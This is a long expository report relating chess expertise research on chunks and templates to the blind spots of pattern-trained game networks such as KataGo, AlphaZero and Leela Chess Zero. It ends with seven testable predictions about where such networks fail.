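# What human chess expertise research predicts about blind spots in pattern-trained AI systems

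## Chess skill, trained networks and the question that links them

Chess expertise research, a branch of cognitive psychology, studies how strong players perceive positions, remember them and choose moves. One of its central claims is that much of their skill is recognition. Through years of play and study, masters build up a large store of familiar patterns that bring plausible moves to mind. Neural networks have also become very strong at chess and Go, in a way that looks similar from a distance. They learn statistical regularities from examples or from games they play against themselves, so this report calls them "pattern-trained systems". It is an open question whether the similarity is deep enough for research on people to predict where these systems fail, and the answer matters to anyone who has to check their work.

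In the board game Go, two players surround territory with stones. The program KataGo is far stronger than any professional on even terms. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone handicap. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), that gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. Chess masters have characteristic failures too. Bilalić and Gobet (2008) studied one of them, the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps the player from finding a better one. In both cases, great strength exists alongside a particular weakness, and the two may have the same source.

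### Why psychologists chose chess

Reingold and Sheridan trace the origin of modern expertise research, not just research on games, to experiments with chess players. Chess attracts researchers partly because it has a numerical scale of skill. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* that the usual signs of an expert in many fields are reputation and completed education. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, lists this scale among the game's advantages, along with large databases of games and a long exchange of ideas with artificial intelligence.

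The number is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore score about 0.76 per game, and one rated 400 points above about 0.91. After each event, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores. Gobet treats 200 points as one standard deviation of skill and puts masters at 2200 and above, experts at 2000 to 2200, and class A and B club players in the two bands below that. Küchelmann and colleagues, however, count anyone rated 1850 or above as an expert, so the rating is a better guide to skill than the label.

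Ratings describe players, while single moves are commonly measured by centipawn loss, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best move a chess engine can find, in hundredths of a pawn. If the engine's best move leaves White 1.5 pawns ahead and White's actual move leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead, the loss is 120 centipawns. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, calls engine scoring a mixed blessing. It is objective, but a count of large losses picks up mainly gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players probably lose more games through small errors that add up.

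The other attraction is that an experimenter can move one piece or scatter all of them and still know exactly what has changed. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes two grades of scrambling. Ordinary random positions keep some of the game's constraints, such as a single white king and at most eight black pawns. In "truly random" positions, every piece is equally likely to appear, so even those constraints are removed. A researcher can therefore reduce familiarity in steps while the board and the pieces stay the same.

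### Seeing good moves early

De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, reported sessions that he had held between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. He showed each player a position from a real game that the player had not seen, and asked for a move as though in a tournament, with every thought spoken aloud. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He expected masters to choose better moves and to calculate deeper. They did choose better moves. On depth, the averages for five grandmasters and five experts who faced the same position hardly differ:

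| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to decide | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line, in half-moves (a move by one side) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |

Even the difference in thinking time was due in large part to one expert who thought for 22 minutes. But four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that the difference lay in what the players looked at. A grandmaster saw at once what mattered in the position, and the lines he did calculate were relevant.

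If that is right, the difference ought to show within seconds, before players can calculate much. De Groot tested this in 1944 with four players: Euwe, De Groot himself as a weak master, a former champion of Utrecht as the expert, and a weaker club player. They looked at positions from obscure master games for between 2 and 15 seconds, then reconstructed them from memory. Over fourteen positions, Euwe and De Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the Utrecht champion 68% and the club player 51%, although the last two often had slightly longer to look. After five seconds with one 22-piece position, Euwe placed every piece correctly and had also noticed the only winning move. Gobet cites De Groot's remark that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

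In one trial of the same series, the experimenter mistakenly put a black pawn where a black bishop belonged. De Groot, who was the subject, looked for seven seconds and said that the position was not right. He then tried to work out where the bishop must be, because in a serious game Black could not be a piece down. He ruled out one square after another using the relations between pieces that he did remember, and only as an afterthought allowed that there might be no bishop. This was a single trial, and he left the position out of the totals, but his knowledge of what such positions contain nearly led him to add a piece that was not on the board. Other recall errors were similar, in that players often put a piece on a square where it would be well placed.

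Küchelmann and colleagues note that critics have objected to the original study's small sample (ten protocols, and four players in the memory test), its statistics and its choice of participants. The experts were also strong players already, so the comparison is little evidence about beginners. Gobet gave the same position to 48 Swiss players and found that the original result roughly held but was too simple. Average depth of search rose with skill, by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 Elo points, but masters examined no more positions in total than experts or class A players did, and they considered the fewest first moves of any group. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), a further replication, found that stronger players search faster and otherwise supported the original conclusions. Together, these studies support the modest conclusion that strong players see good moves early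 and look somewhat deeper on average, without searching much more widely.

### How the machines choose a move

KataGo has one part that resembles the early seeing and another that resembles the calculation. The first is a neural network with two outputs. Wang and colleagues describe a policy head (or policy network), which assigns a probability to every possible next move, and a value head (or value network), which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A single pass through the network produces both outputs without examining any future moves.

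The second part is search, which means examining future moves before choosing. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, the result feeds back into the averages of all the moves that led there, and the next walk begins. At each fork the program takes the move with the highest score, which in the common form is

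Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far below the move, P is the probability the policy head gave it, N is the number of walks that have passed through the fork, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The search explores moves with a high P early and may barely explore a move with a very low P, however good it is. Go researchers measure search in visits per move, with roughly one visit for each walk. Wang and colleagues estimate that their KataGo network without search plays like one of the hundred best European players, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

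The network learns by self-play. The program plays against itself, using tree search to choose better moves than the policy head's initial output. Training then adjusts the policy head to favour the moves selected through search and the value head to predict each game's winner. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. This process needs no human games, but the network learns only from positions produced by its own play or by something the developers add.

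Chess networks can also learn by imitation. A researcher runs a conventional engine on a large number of positions, records its preferred move or evaluation for each, and trains a network to reproduce that answer in one pass. Such a network may do no explicit search during play, so it shows fairly clearly what recognition alone can do. Language models are a less clear-cut case. They receive the position as text, either as the list of moves so far or as a string describing the contents of each square, and predict how the text continues. This setup doesn't enforce the rules of chess, so a language model can fluently propose an illegal move.

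It is useful to compare the policy head to a master's first glance and tree search to a master's calculation, but the program can search far more. The grandmasters in the table mentioned 35 moves on average in nearly ten minutes, while KataGo can add thousands of positions to its tree while choosing one move.

### Unfamiliar positions and blind spots

An unfamiliar position here means one unlike those that a player or network learned from, or "out-of-distribution" in machine learning terms. Almost every chess position after the opening is new, but it can still be familiar. De Groot's players had never seen his test positions, but these came from master games and were full of ordinary castled kings and pawn structures, so they were familiar to a master. A board of scattered pieces is unfamiliar even to a master. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and for a network it depends on training data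 that outsiders often cannot inspect.

A blind spot is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system fails consistently. This excludes isolated blunders and general weakness. Blind spots also differ from unfamiliar inputs, since a player may handle a strange position well by calculating, and the Einstellung effect occurs in positions that look familiar.

Ratings are poor at revealing blind spots. An Elo rating averages over the positions that come up in ordinary play, so a player can have a very high rating and still fail every time in a kind of position that rarely arises. The formula also places all players on a single scale, so anyone who beats a strong player should beat a weaker one even more easily. Wang and colleagues looked for a case that violates this ordering. The opponent they trained beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the opponent. No set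 of three ratings can represent this cycle, which is good evidence that the opponent exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than simply playing better Go.

### What the comparison could add

The two fields are worth bringing together because each has something the other lacks. Psychologists have spent decades running controlled experiments that vary familiarity and measure the effect on experts. They also have detailed theories of how a master stores chunks (familiar groups of pieces) and templates (larger patterns with open slots), which can be used to predict failures. They can't retrain a grandmaster on different games or test one person on a million positions, but both are possible with a network, though expensive. If the human theories also helped engineers predict which kinds of position a network would get wrong, the engineers could test those first instead of waiting for an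 adversary to find them.

There is a serious reason to doubt that research on human chess players can predict the blind spots of trained networks. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's failures as quite different from human mistakes, and the clearest evidence is that amateurs can beat the program they built to defeat KataGo. A common cause could still produce different mistakes in people and networks that learned from different games, but that needs evidence. Similar failures would also be weak evidence of a common cause, because two systems can fail in the same position for unrelated reasons.

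Chess psychology and artificial intelligence research used to be closer. In his 1978 preface, De Groot remarked that AI specialists had lately been quoting his book particularly often. Today the two fields rarely cite each other. The related-work section of Wang and colleagues covers image classifiers, simulated robots and poker, but not chess psychology. Gobet and colleagues, reviewing computational models of chunks and schemata in 2015, mentioned neural networks in only half a sentence. No study appears to have derived predictions from template theory and tested them on trained networks. Most links between the two fields are therefore inferred from experiments designed for other purposes, and anyone making the predictions now already knows how the Go programs lost.

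## How chunks and templates store what a player knows

To predict where a player who relies on recognition will fail, we need to know what the player has stored and how a position brings it to mind. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) laid the groundwork for what became known as chunking theory, in which long-term memory holds each chunk as one unit that the player recognises in a single step. Template theory, which Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon published in 1996, adds templates to the chunks. Both theories exist at least partly as computer programs, so their claims about memory capacity and learning speed are specific enough to test. Some of the original figures turned out to be wrong.

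### From the board to a candidate move

The programs reach a chunk through a discrimination network, a branching series of tests on what is in view. The design comes from EPAM, a general model of perception and learning by Edward Feigenbaum and Simon. Each node tests one feature, such as which piece stands on a certain square, and the result determines which branch the program follows. The path ends at a node with an "image", the stored list of pieces that make up the chunk. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the theory allows about 10 milliseconds per test, so even a long series takes no longer than a glance.

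A castled king makes a simple example. Castling is a move that tucks the king behind its pawns near the corner. Suppose that Black castled some time ago and now has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7 (the letter gives the column and the number the row). Black's rook has since left that corner, and White has a rook on e1 with a clear path up the board. In simplified form, the process runs as follows:

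1. The player's eye lands on g8, and the network's test of that square finds a black king.
2. Tests of f7, g7 and h7 find a black pawn on each.
3. These results lead to a node whose image is "king on g8 behind three unmoved pawns". A pointer to the node goes into short-term memory, where it takes up one place but gives access to four pieces.
4. The chunk is also the "if" part of an if–then rule, called a production: if this chunk is present, consider a check along Black's back row. The move rook to e8 comes to mind.
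5. The player imagines the move, and recognition runs again on the imagined board. Black's own pawns block the king's escape, so if no black piece can capture the rook or step in between, the move is checkmate.

This last step makes search part of the theory, though critics have often read the theory as leaving it out. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, point out that Chase and Simon described this loop, in which each imagined position triggers new patterns that suggest the next moves to examine.

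If the h-pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, and the same check achieves much less. A network without a test for the h-pawn would sort both positions to the same node and return the same move. When a position conflicts with the image at the node it reached, EPAM and its successors add a test that separates the two (discrimination). When the position is compatible with the image, they add detail to the image (familiarisation). The distinctions a player can draw at a glance therefore depend on the positions the player has studied.

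*A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) describes the first version of CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures), the program that later implemented template theory. The program begins by fixating one of the four central squares and takes in the 25 squares around it. It sorts what it finds, stores a pointer, and tries to enlarge the biggest chunk recognised so far. It then picks another square and repeats the process, making about 20 fixations in 5 seconds. When picking a square, it first tries to continue down the network from the last node it reached, so it looks where the next test applies. Its stored knowledge therefore affects where it looks as well as how it interprets what it sees. The program can still find a feature that no test covers, because it also follows lines of attack and checks key regions of the board, but it gets less help from memory.

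### The 1973 experiments

To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon tested a master, a class A club player and a beginner. They used ten middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, ten endgame positions with 12 to 15, and eight boards with randomly placed pieces. Half of each kind were used in a copy task and half in a recall task. In the copy task, the player rebuilt a position on a second board while the original stayed in view, and a video camera recorded every glance at the original. The recall task was De Groot's, in which the player looks at a position for 5 seconds and then rebuilds it from memory, but here the player looked again and started over until the reconstruction was perfect.

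| | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct after one look, middlegame | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces correct after one look, endgame | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Copying: average seconds between two pieces with a glance in between | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Recall, middlegame: pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Recall, middlegame: pieces in the first chunk | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
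| Recall, middlegame: chunks per position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The chunk figures depend on a rule about timing. When players copied a position, they seldom took more than 2 seconds between pieces that they placed without looking back at it. Chase and Simon assumed that players take in one chunk per glance, so they treated a pause of more than 2 seconds during recall as the start of a new chunk. To test the rule, they recorded whether every two pieces placed in succession had certain relations: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs within a chunk had many of these relations, whereas pairs separated by a long pause had only about as many as expected by chance.

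The master produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces over fourteen positions, and more than three quarters were ordinary pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. Recall also depended on how familiar the position was, even among positions from real games. He recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 that De Groot's strongest players had managed, and complained that he could not get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book he placed 81% of the pieces, up from 62%, and the two weaker players improved by about as much. He recognised the particular game in four of the nine positions within a second, but this made almost no difference to his score, which was 83% on those four and 79% on the rest.

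One result went against the theory, because the master recalled more chunks than the weaker players. If everyone has the same short-term capacity, better players should recall larger chunks but the same number of them. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might be organising his chunks into something larger, or filling gaps with good guesses that their scoring could not distinguish from memory.

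Their evidence from relations between pieces has also weakened. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players, none of them a master, with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. They identified chunks by finding pieces that a person recalled together on two successive attempts, without using timing. The players' largest chunks averaged 4.56 pieces, against 2.60 for the non-players, and among the players the size of the largest chunks correlated with rating at 0.60. But two successive pieces within a chunk had about as many relations for non-players as for players (2.66 against 2.81). People evidently group pieces by colour, type and nearness without knowing any chess, so a high count of relations does not show that a group reflects chess knowledge. The players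 had a clear lead only in relations of attack and defence, with about twice as many as the non-players. Chunk size is therefore better evidence for the theory than the number of relations.

### How many chunks a master needs

The often-quoted figure of 50,000 chunks comes from a simulation. In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote MAPP, a program that recognised groups of pieces through an EPAM-style network and kept pointers to them in a short-term memory of fixed size. According to Gobet, MAPP recalled more than class A players did but less than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its performance that master-level recall would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Later writers usually reduced this range to the single figure of 50,000. Simon and Chase remarked that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten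 years.

In the theory, storing a new chunk takes about 8 seconds, so storing 50,000 would take roughly 111 hours, which a keen player could fit into a few months. The storage rate alone therefore can't explain why mastery takes a decade. Gobet attributes the rest of the time to learning templates and the rules that lead from patterns to moves, and to linking all of these together.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the estimate of 50,000 chunks was far too high. If a chunk records where pieces stand relative to one another and not which squares they occupy, one chunk could cover a castled king on either side of the board, or the same group shifted by a column. On that assumption, he argued, 2,500 chunks might be enough. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, replied that players recall a position less well when an experimenter mirrors or shifts it, which should not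 happen if chunks ignore location. That is a good reason to think chunks are tied to squares, but only indirect support for any particular total.

Gobet tested the first version of CHREST at three stages of learning, with 630, 2,175 and 3,646 nodes in its network. Recall hardly improved from one stage to the next, and all three networks performed like class A players, so the tests did not yet show that a larger store of chunks produces a master's memory. The estimate of 50,000 chunks is safest treated as an order of magnitude, and it depends heavily on what counts as one chunk.

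### Several boards at five seconds each

Chunking theory predicts that a demanding task before recall should wipe out a player's memory of a briefly seen position. If storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes 8 seconds, a player who sees a position for 5 seconds can hold it only in short-term memory, as a handful of pointers. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds and, in some conditions, do other work in the meantime. Gobet reports that recall fell by only 6 to 8%. It fell little even when players had to find the best move in a different position.

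Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players from class A to grandmaster up to five positions, for 5 seconds each, then asked them to rebuild them all. The percentage of correct pieces fell with each extra board, but the total number rose. Across this and a similar experiment by other researchers, players could handle about four or five boards with reasonable accuracy, say 60%. The original theory can't explain this, because seven chunks of at most five pieces come to 35 pieces, barely more than the 32 that start a single game. One chess master eventually learned to reproduce nine boards with more than 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. He had 8 seconds per board and a memory aid based on the names of world champions, so his result is weaker evidence of how masters normally see a position.

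An exact arrangement of fifteen pieces rarely recurs. A chunk that large would let a master remember much of a board with one pointer, but the master would need an enormous store of such chunks to have the right one for each position. Suppose a common type of position has four details that vary independently, each with three usual forms. A memory made only of fixed chunks would need 81 of them to cover every combination.

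A template with one fixed core and four slots can cover a whole set of related positions. The core is a large chunk that stays the same across those positions, and each slot holds something that varies, such as a piece, a smaller chunk, or a plan. Filling a slot takes less than a second, but creating a template is as slow as other learning. A slot forms when several branches below a node test the same kind of information, such as the contents of one square. A player who sees five boards can use one template for each and fill in its details in the time available. Those details go into long-term memory, where a distracting task does less harm.

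Players have templates only for types of position they have studied or played a great deal. An unusual position activates only ordinary chunks. A slot may also contain a default value, which stands in for a detail the player has not checked. This might explain De Groot's near-mistake with the missing bishop.

The theory also gives templates a role in choosing moves. Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, lists three ways they may help a player calculate. They let the player quickly store positions reached along the way, they let the player think ahead from one type of position to another and not only from move to move, and they make up for the fading of the player's mental image of the board.

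### Larger chunks, and fewer of them

Template theory puts the capacity of visual short-term memory at three chunks. That is well below Chase and Simon's seven and close to the four that the psychologist Nelson Cowan proposed for short-term memory in general. The theory also predicts that masters' largest chunks will contain fifteen pieces or more. Chase and Simon found no chunks that large, but their players handled real pieces, and a hand can hold only four or five at once. When a player stopped to pick up more, the pause would look like the end of a chunk.

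Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested this by having the same twelve people use both a physical board and a computer display. Accuracy was similar on both, with four masters recalling 70% of the pieces in game positions, four class B players 45% and four novices 17%. But the apparent chunks differed greatly. The masters' largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the computer and 7.5 on the physical board. The average number of chunks was below three for every group on the computer, but 4.5 for masters and 4.8 for class B players on the physical board.

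The two estimates of capacity are less comparable than they look. Chase and Simon counted a piece placed on its own as a chunk. Gobet and Clarkson left such pieces out because many of them seemed to be guesses, which is reasonable but lowers the count. They also acknowledge that a player might join two smaller chunks while rebuilding the board, making the recorded chunk larger than any held in memory. Their study had only four masters, and several of its conditions gave a number nearer to two, so it supports large chunks more strongly than a capacity of exactly three.

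### Rival accounts

Holding's own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), attributes masters' strength to better search, better judgement of the positions at the end of each line, and general knowledge that lets them remember the gist of a position. His best evidence came from a 1982 experiment with Robert Reynolds, in which players rated from about 1000 to 2200 saw scrambled positions. Stronger players did not remember the positions any better, but they searched more effectively for a good move in them. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can appear in the positions a player imagines during search, which a memory test on the starting position would miss. This is possible, but a scrambled board stays unfamiliar for several moves, and the experiment did not measure what players recognised during search. Gobet and Simon accept two of Holding's other criticisms, that the original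 chunks were too small and that experts store positions in long-term memory faster than the theory allowed. Template theory was largely a response to these problems. Gobet and Simon's main complaint about SEEK is that it does not specify how a master finds the right piece of general knowledge within seconds.

K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed the theory of long-term working memory in 1995. In this theory, experts build a retrieval structure, a stable set of cues that lets them store new information directly in long-term memory. For chess, the structure corresponds to the 64 squares. The theory readily explains Charness's result. It also fits an experiment in which Pertti Saariluoma dictated positions one piece at a time, about one every 2 seconds. Experts recalled more than 80% of a game position and up to 60% of a random one, although they never saw the pieces together.

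Recall after very short exposures is harder for this theory to explain. Storing 32 pieces in 5 seconds leaves about 160 milliseconds for each, while the other experts that Ericsson and Kintsch discuss need at least a second per item. Masters can place about 70% of a position after seeing it for one second. The theory could allow experts to store whole patterns instead of single pieces, but Gobet notes that pattern recognition would then explain the recall. When Gobet wrote a program based on the theory, recall of dictated positions ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the settings. Gobet and colleagues conclude that the theory is too vague to refute, but concede that a different program might do better.

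The third rival, constraint attunement, came from Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang in 1998. They proposed that experts adapt to the constraints that matter for the goals of their field, and that their memory advantage depends on how many of those constraints the material preserves. This explains why the advantage shrinks on scrambled boards. The theory applies to any field and assumes nothing about what happens in the mind, but it therefore makes no predictions about chunks. For boards with every constraint removed, Vicente and Wang expected skill to have no effect, while CHREST predicted a small effect, which Gobet and Andrew Waters later found.

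| Theory | Units in short-term memory after 5 seconds | Largest unit | Loss after a distracting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking theory | about 7 | about 5 pieces | large |
| Template theory | 3 | 15 pieces or more | small |
| SEEK | no figure | no figure | small |
| Long-term working memory | no fixed limit | no figure | small |
| Constraint attunement | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

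Template theory has the best record on these measures, partly because it makes the most predictions. Gobet and Simon carried out or reviewed many of the tests, so their verdict on the competing theories is not neutral.

Some evidence still suggests that experts have knowledge that piece patterns do not easily capture. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that strategic concepts account for part of the experts' advantage. One example is the "bad bishop", which stands on the same colour of square as several pawns. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop but share no arrangement of pieces, so a chunk tied to particular squares could not cover both. Template theory allows for such concepts, because a template can include plans and strategic features and a player can retrieve it through a verbal description. But the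 1993 version of CHREST did not implement this part of the theory, and its match with human recall came from piece patterns alone.

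## What the theory predicts for trained networks

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. They recovered many, but did poorly on the number of pawns on squares of a bishop's colour, which is what makes a bishop bad. Their method may be at fault, since it struggled with pawn concepts in general. Still, template theory can predict a network's failures only if the network's knowledge resembles a master's in the relevant ways.

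### Where chunk memory and networks are alike

Human experts and trained networks both learn most about what they see most often. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero-style programs in four board games simpler than chess. A position's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/rank, where rank 1 is the most common position (Zipf's law). In Connect Four, the networks predicted results best in the most common positions, and their errors grew steadily with rarity, as a frequency-based account would predict. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, because the rare positions came later in the game, had fewer continuations, and were easier to solve by calculation. The networks were small, though, and the analysis left out positions that occurred only once, which were the majority.

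Chunk memory and neural networks also both reuse parts. A chunk can help in any position that contains it, and each layer of AlphaZero's network applies the same small filters across the whole board. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, call the branching tests of a chunk memory "somewhat analogous" to the hidden layers of a neural network (those between input and output). Their chunking program learned to tell two chess openings apart with about 85% accuracy, using about 3,000 chunks and no hand-written chess features.

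### Where they differ

A chunk memory keeps each chunk at its own node, so it can add a new test without disturbing the rest. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights shared across many positions, so a change that helps in one position can hurt in another. Neumann and Gros saw something like this in the game of Oware. Their largest network first improved on early-game positions, then got worse at them while it was still improving on late-game ones.

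Some networks also have symmetries built in. Human chunks seem to be tied to particular squares, but AlphaZero's filters can detect the same local pattern in different places. The program also orients the board from the perspective of the side to move, so what it learns as White also applies when it plays Black. Neither feature makes it treat a position and its left-right mirror image alike.

A network can also get far more practice than a person. The AlphaZero run that McGrath and colleagues analysed had a million training steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 4.1 billion positions including repeats. A person who studied a new position every ten seconds for 10,000 hours would get through 3.6 million, roughly a thousandth as many. Unfamiliar positions should therefore be much rarer for a network than for a master.

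Finally, a coach can tell a player a rule in one sentence, and the player can apply it in the next game. A network trained only on games cannot use such advice, so its developers must supply examples or write extra code. Language models are a partial exception because their training text includes the rules and a lot of commentary.

Masters and networks probably also store different patterns. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. Research on masters might therefore predict the kinds of failure a network has, but the positions that trouble masters would be a poor guide to those that trouble the network.

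### What researchers have found inside the networks

The term "pattern-trained" describes how a network got its skill. The training could in principle have produced anything from a table of remembered positions to a general method of calculation.

McGrath and colleagues looked for known concepts in AlphaZero using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity. AlphaZero had never trained on a human game, yet a probe fitted halfway through its 20 layers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in a conventional chess engine's scores. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. But a probe only shows that information is present, and the network may not use it.

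Jenner, Kapur and colleagues went further in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) by intervening on a network's activity. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-type engine, with its search switched off. For each of 22,500 puzzles, they ran the network on a slightly altered version and copied the activity for a single square into a run on the original. A large change in the output meant that the activity on that square had mattered. In the middle layers, the destination square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, stood out. Replacing its activity reduced the odds of the correct move by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy.

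This is good evidence that the network does more than match the current board to a stored answer. However, the researchers picked puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also found that 78 of the network's 360 components of one type have connections that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These look more like general rules of movement than remembered positions.

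Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, where the signal was weak, and found signs that the network evaluates more than one line. But the components involved varied with the type of puzzle. The one that mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved mattered much less in other tactics. So even the look-ahead seems partly specialised for familiar kinds of position.

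Habit can also override look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Most of these solutions (87%) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of cases the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the calculated solution.

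I would be a little careful with the 71.7%.

The same adjustment also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general test set that no layer had solved. It may therefore have made the network more aggressive in general, and aggressive moves tend to work in puzzles. The override itself is well supported. When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it put 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the override doesn't come from a badly chosen training goal. Such positions most likely never came up in training.

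Go networks show a similar mixture of general and case-specific methods. A ladder is a staircase-shaped sequence of forcing moves that ends in capture at the edge of the board, unless a defending stone already stands in its path. Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with no hand-written ladder features, typically gives the move that continues a ladder a probability of about 40% if the path is clear and 3% if it is blocked. Most of that distinction passes through one of the network's 256 channels, early in the processing, which looks like a compact general method. Yet the network has separate machinery for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, whereas a person who understands ladders applies one rule to all of them. The network also judges ladders of unusual length much less well, probably because players rarely play them out.

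These networks have evidently learned some general procedures, but what was common in training affects where those procedures work and whether they determine the move. This resembles human expertise enough to make the human theories worth trying.

### Seven predictions

The predictions below are inferences from chunking and template theory, adjusted for the differences above.

1. Skill declines gradually as positions become less familiar. A strange position contains fewer useful patterns, but even a scrambled board contains some by chance. A network that played equally well on scrambled boards would refute this, and so would one that collapsed at the first step away from its training games.

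2. A network judges equivalent positions differently. If one version of a position is common in training and its mirror image is rare, the network has more practice with the first. The prediction fails if a network with no built-in mirror symmetry, and no mirrored training examples, judges both the same.

3. A familiar solution crowds out a better one. The policy head's probabilities add up to 1, so a strong tendency towards the usual move leaves less for the unusual one. To test this, researchers can change the position so that the familiar solution no longer works. If the network misses the better move just as often, the familiar one was not to blame.

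4. Familiar parts in a rare overall arrangement lead to confident misjudgements. Each part brings its usual meaning with it, much as an unchecked slot in a template keeps its default value. It would count against this if errors were no more common in such arrangements than in ordinary positions that are equally hard to calculate.

5. Search helps only partly, because learned patterns choose what it examines. In the search formula given earlier, the bonus for an untried move is c × P × √N. With c = 1 and a policy probability of 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 walks and still only 0.1 after 10,000. The value head also judges the positions that the search reaches, so search should correct a bad first choice more easily than a bad evaluation. If a modest amount of search removed the failures altogether, the prediction would be wrong.

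6. Training on failures repairs them locally. A chunk memory that makes a mistake adds a test at the node where it went wrong, and similar mistakes elsewhere remain. This is the least secure of the seven for networks, whose shared weights could spread a repair more widely. The refuting result would be a network that trains on one set of failures and then also withstands new variants designed to beat it.

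7. Systems with similar training share failures. Neumann and Gros found much the same skewed distribution of positions in programs of different sizes, and even in random play, so the rules of a game seem to make some positions rare for everyone. Independently trained networks that failed in unrelated positions would refute this.

There is already some evidence on search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that search hides. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full engine solves the puzzles its final layer gets wrong, although that layer makes solving them take more computation. This fits the distinction in prediction 5, since the value head was nearly always right about those puzzles.

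Predictions 1 and 4 are consistent because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. A network's performance should decline gradually as pieces are scattered, because scattering removes familiar parts a few at a time. The network should fail sharply when an arrangement is new as a whole but every part of it is ordinary, because it then has little to indicate that anything is unusual. An average over scrambled boards would not reveal these sharp failures.

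### The opposing prediction

A network might instead have learned the rules compositionally, using the same general method to work out any position from its parts and their relations. In Go, such a network would find all the stones in a connected group and count the empty points next to them, whatever the group's shape. This method should still work on unusual boards and give the same result for mirror images. Any mistakes should depend on how much calculation a position needs, not on how often similar positions came up in training.

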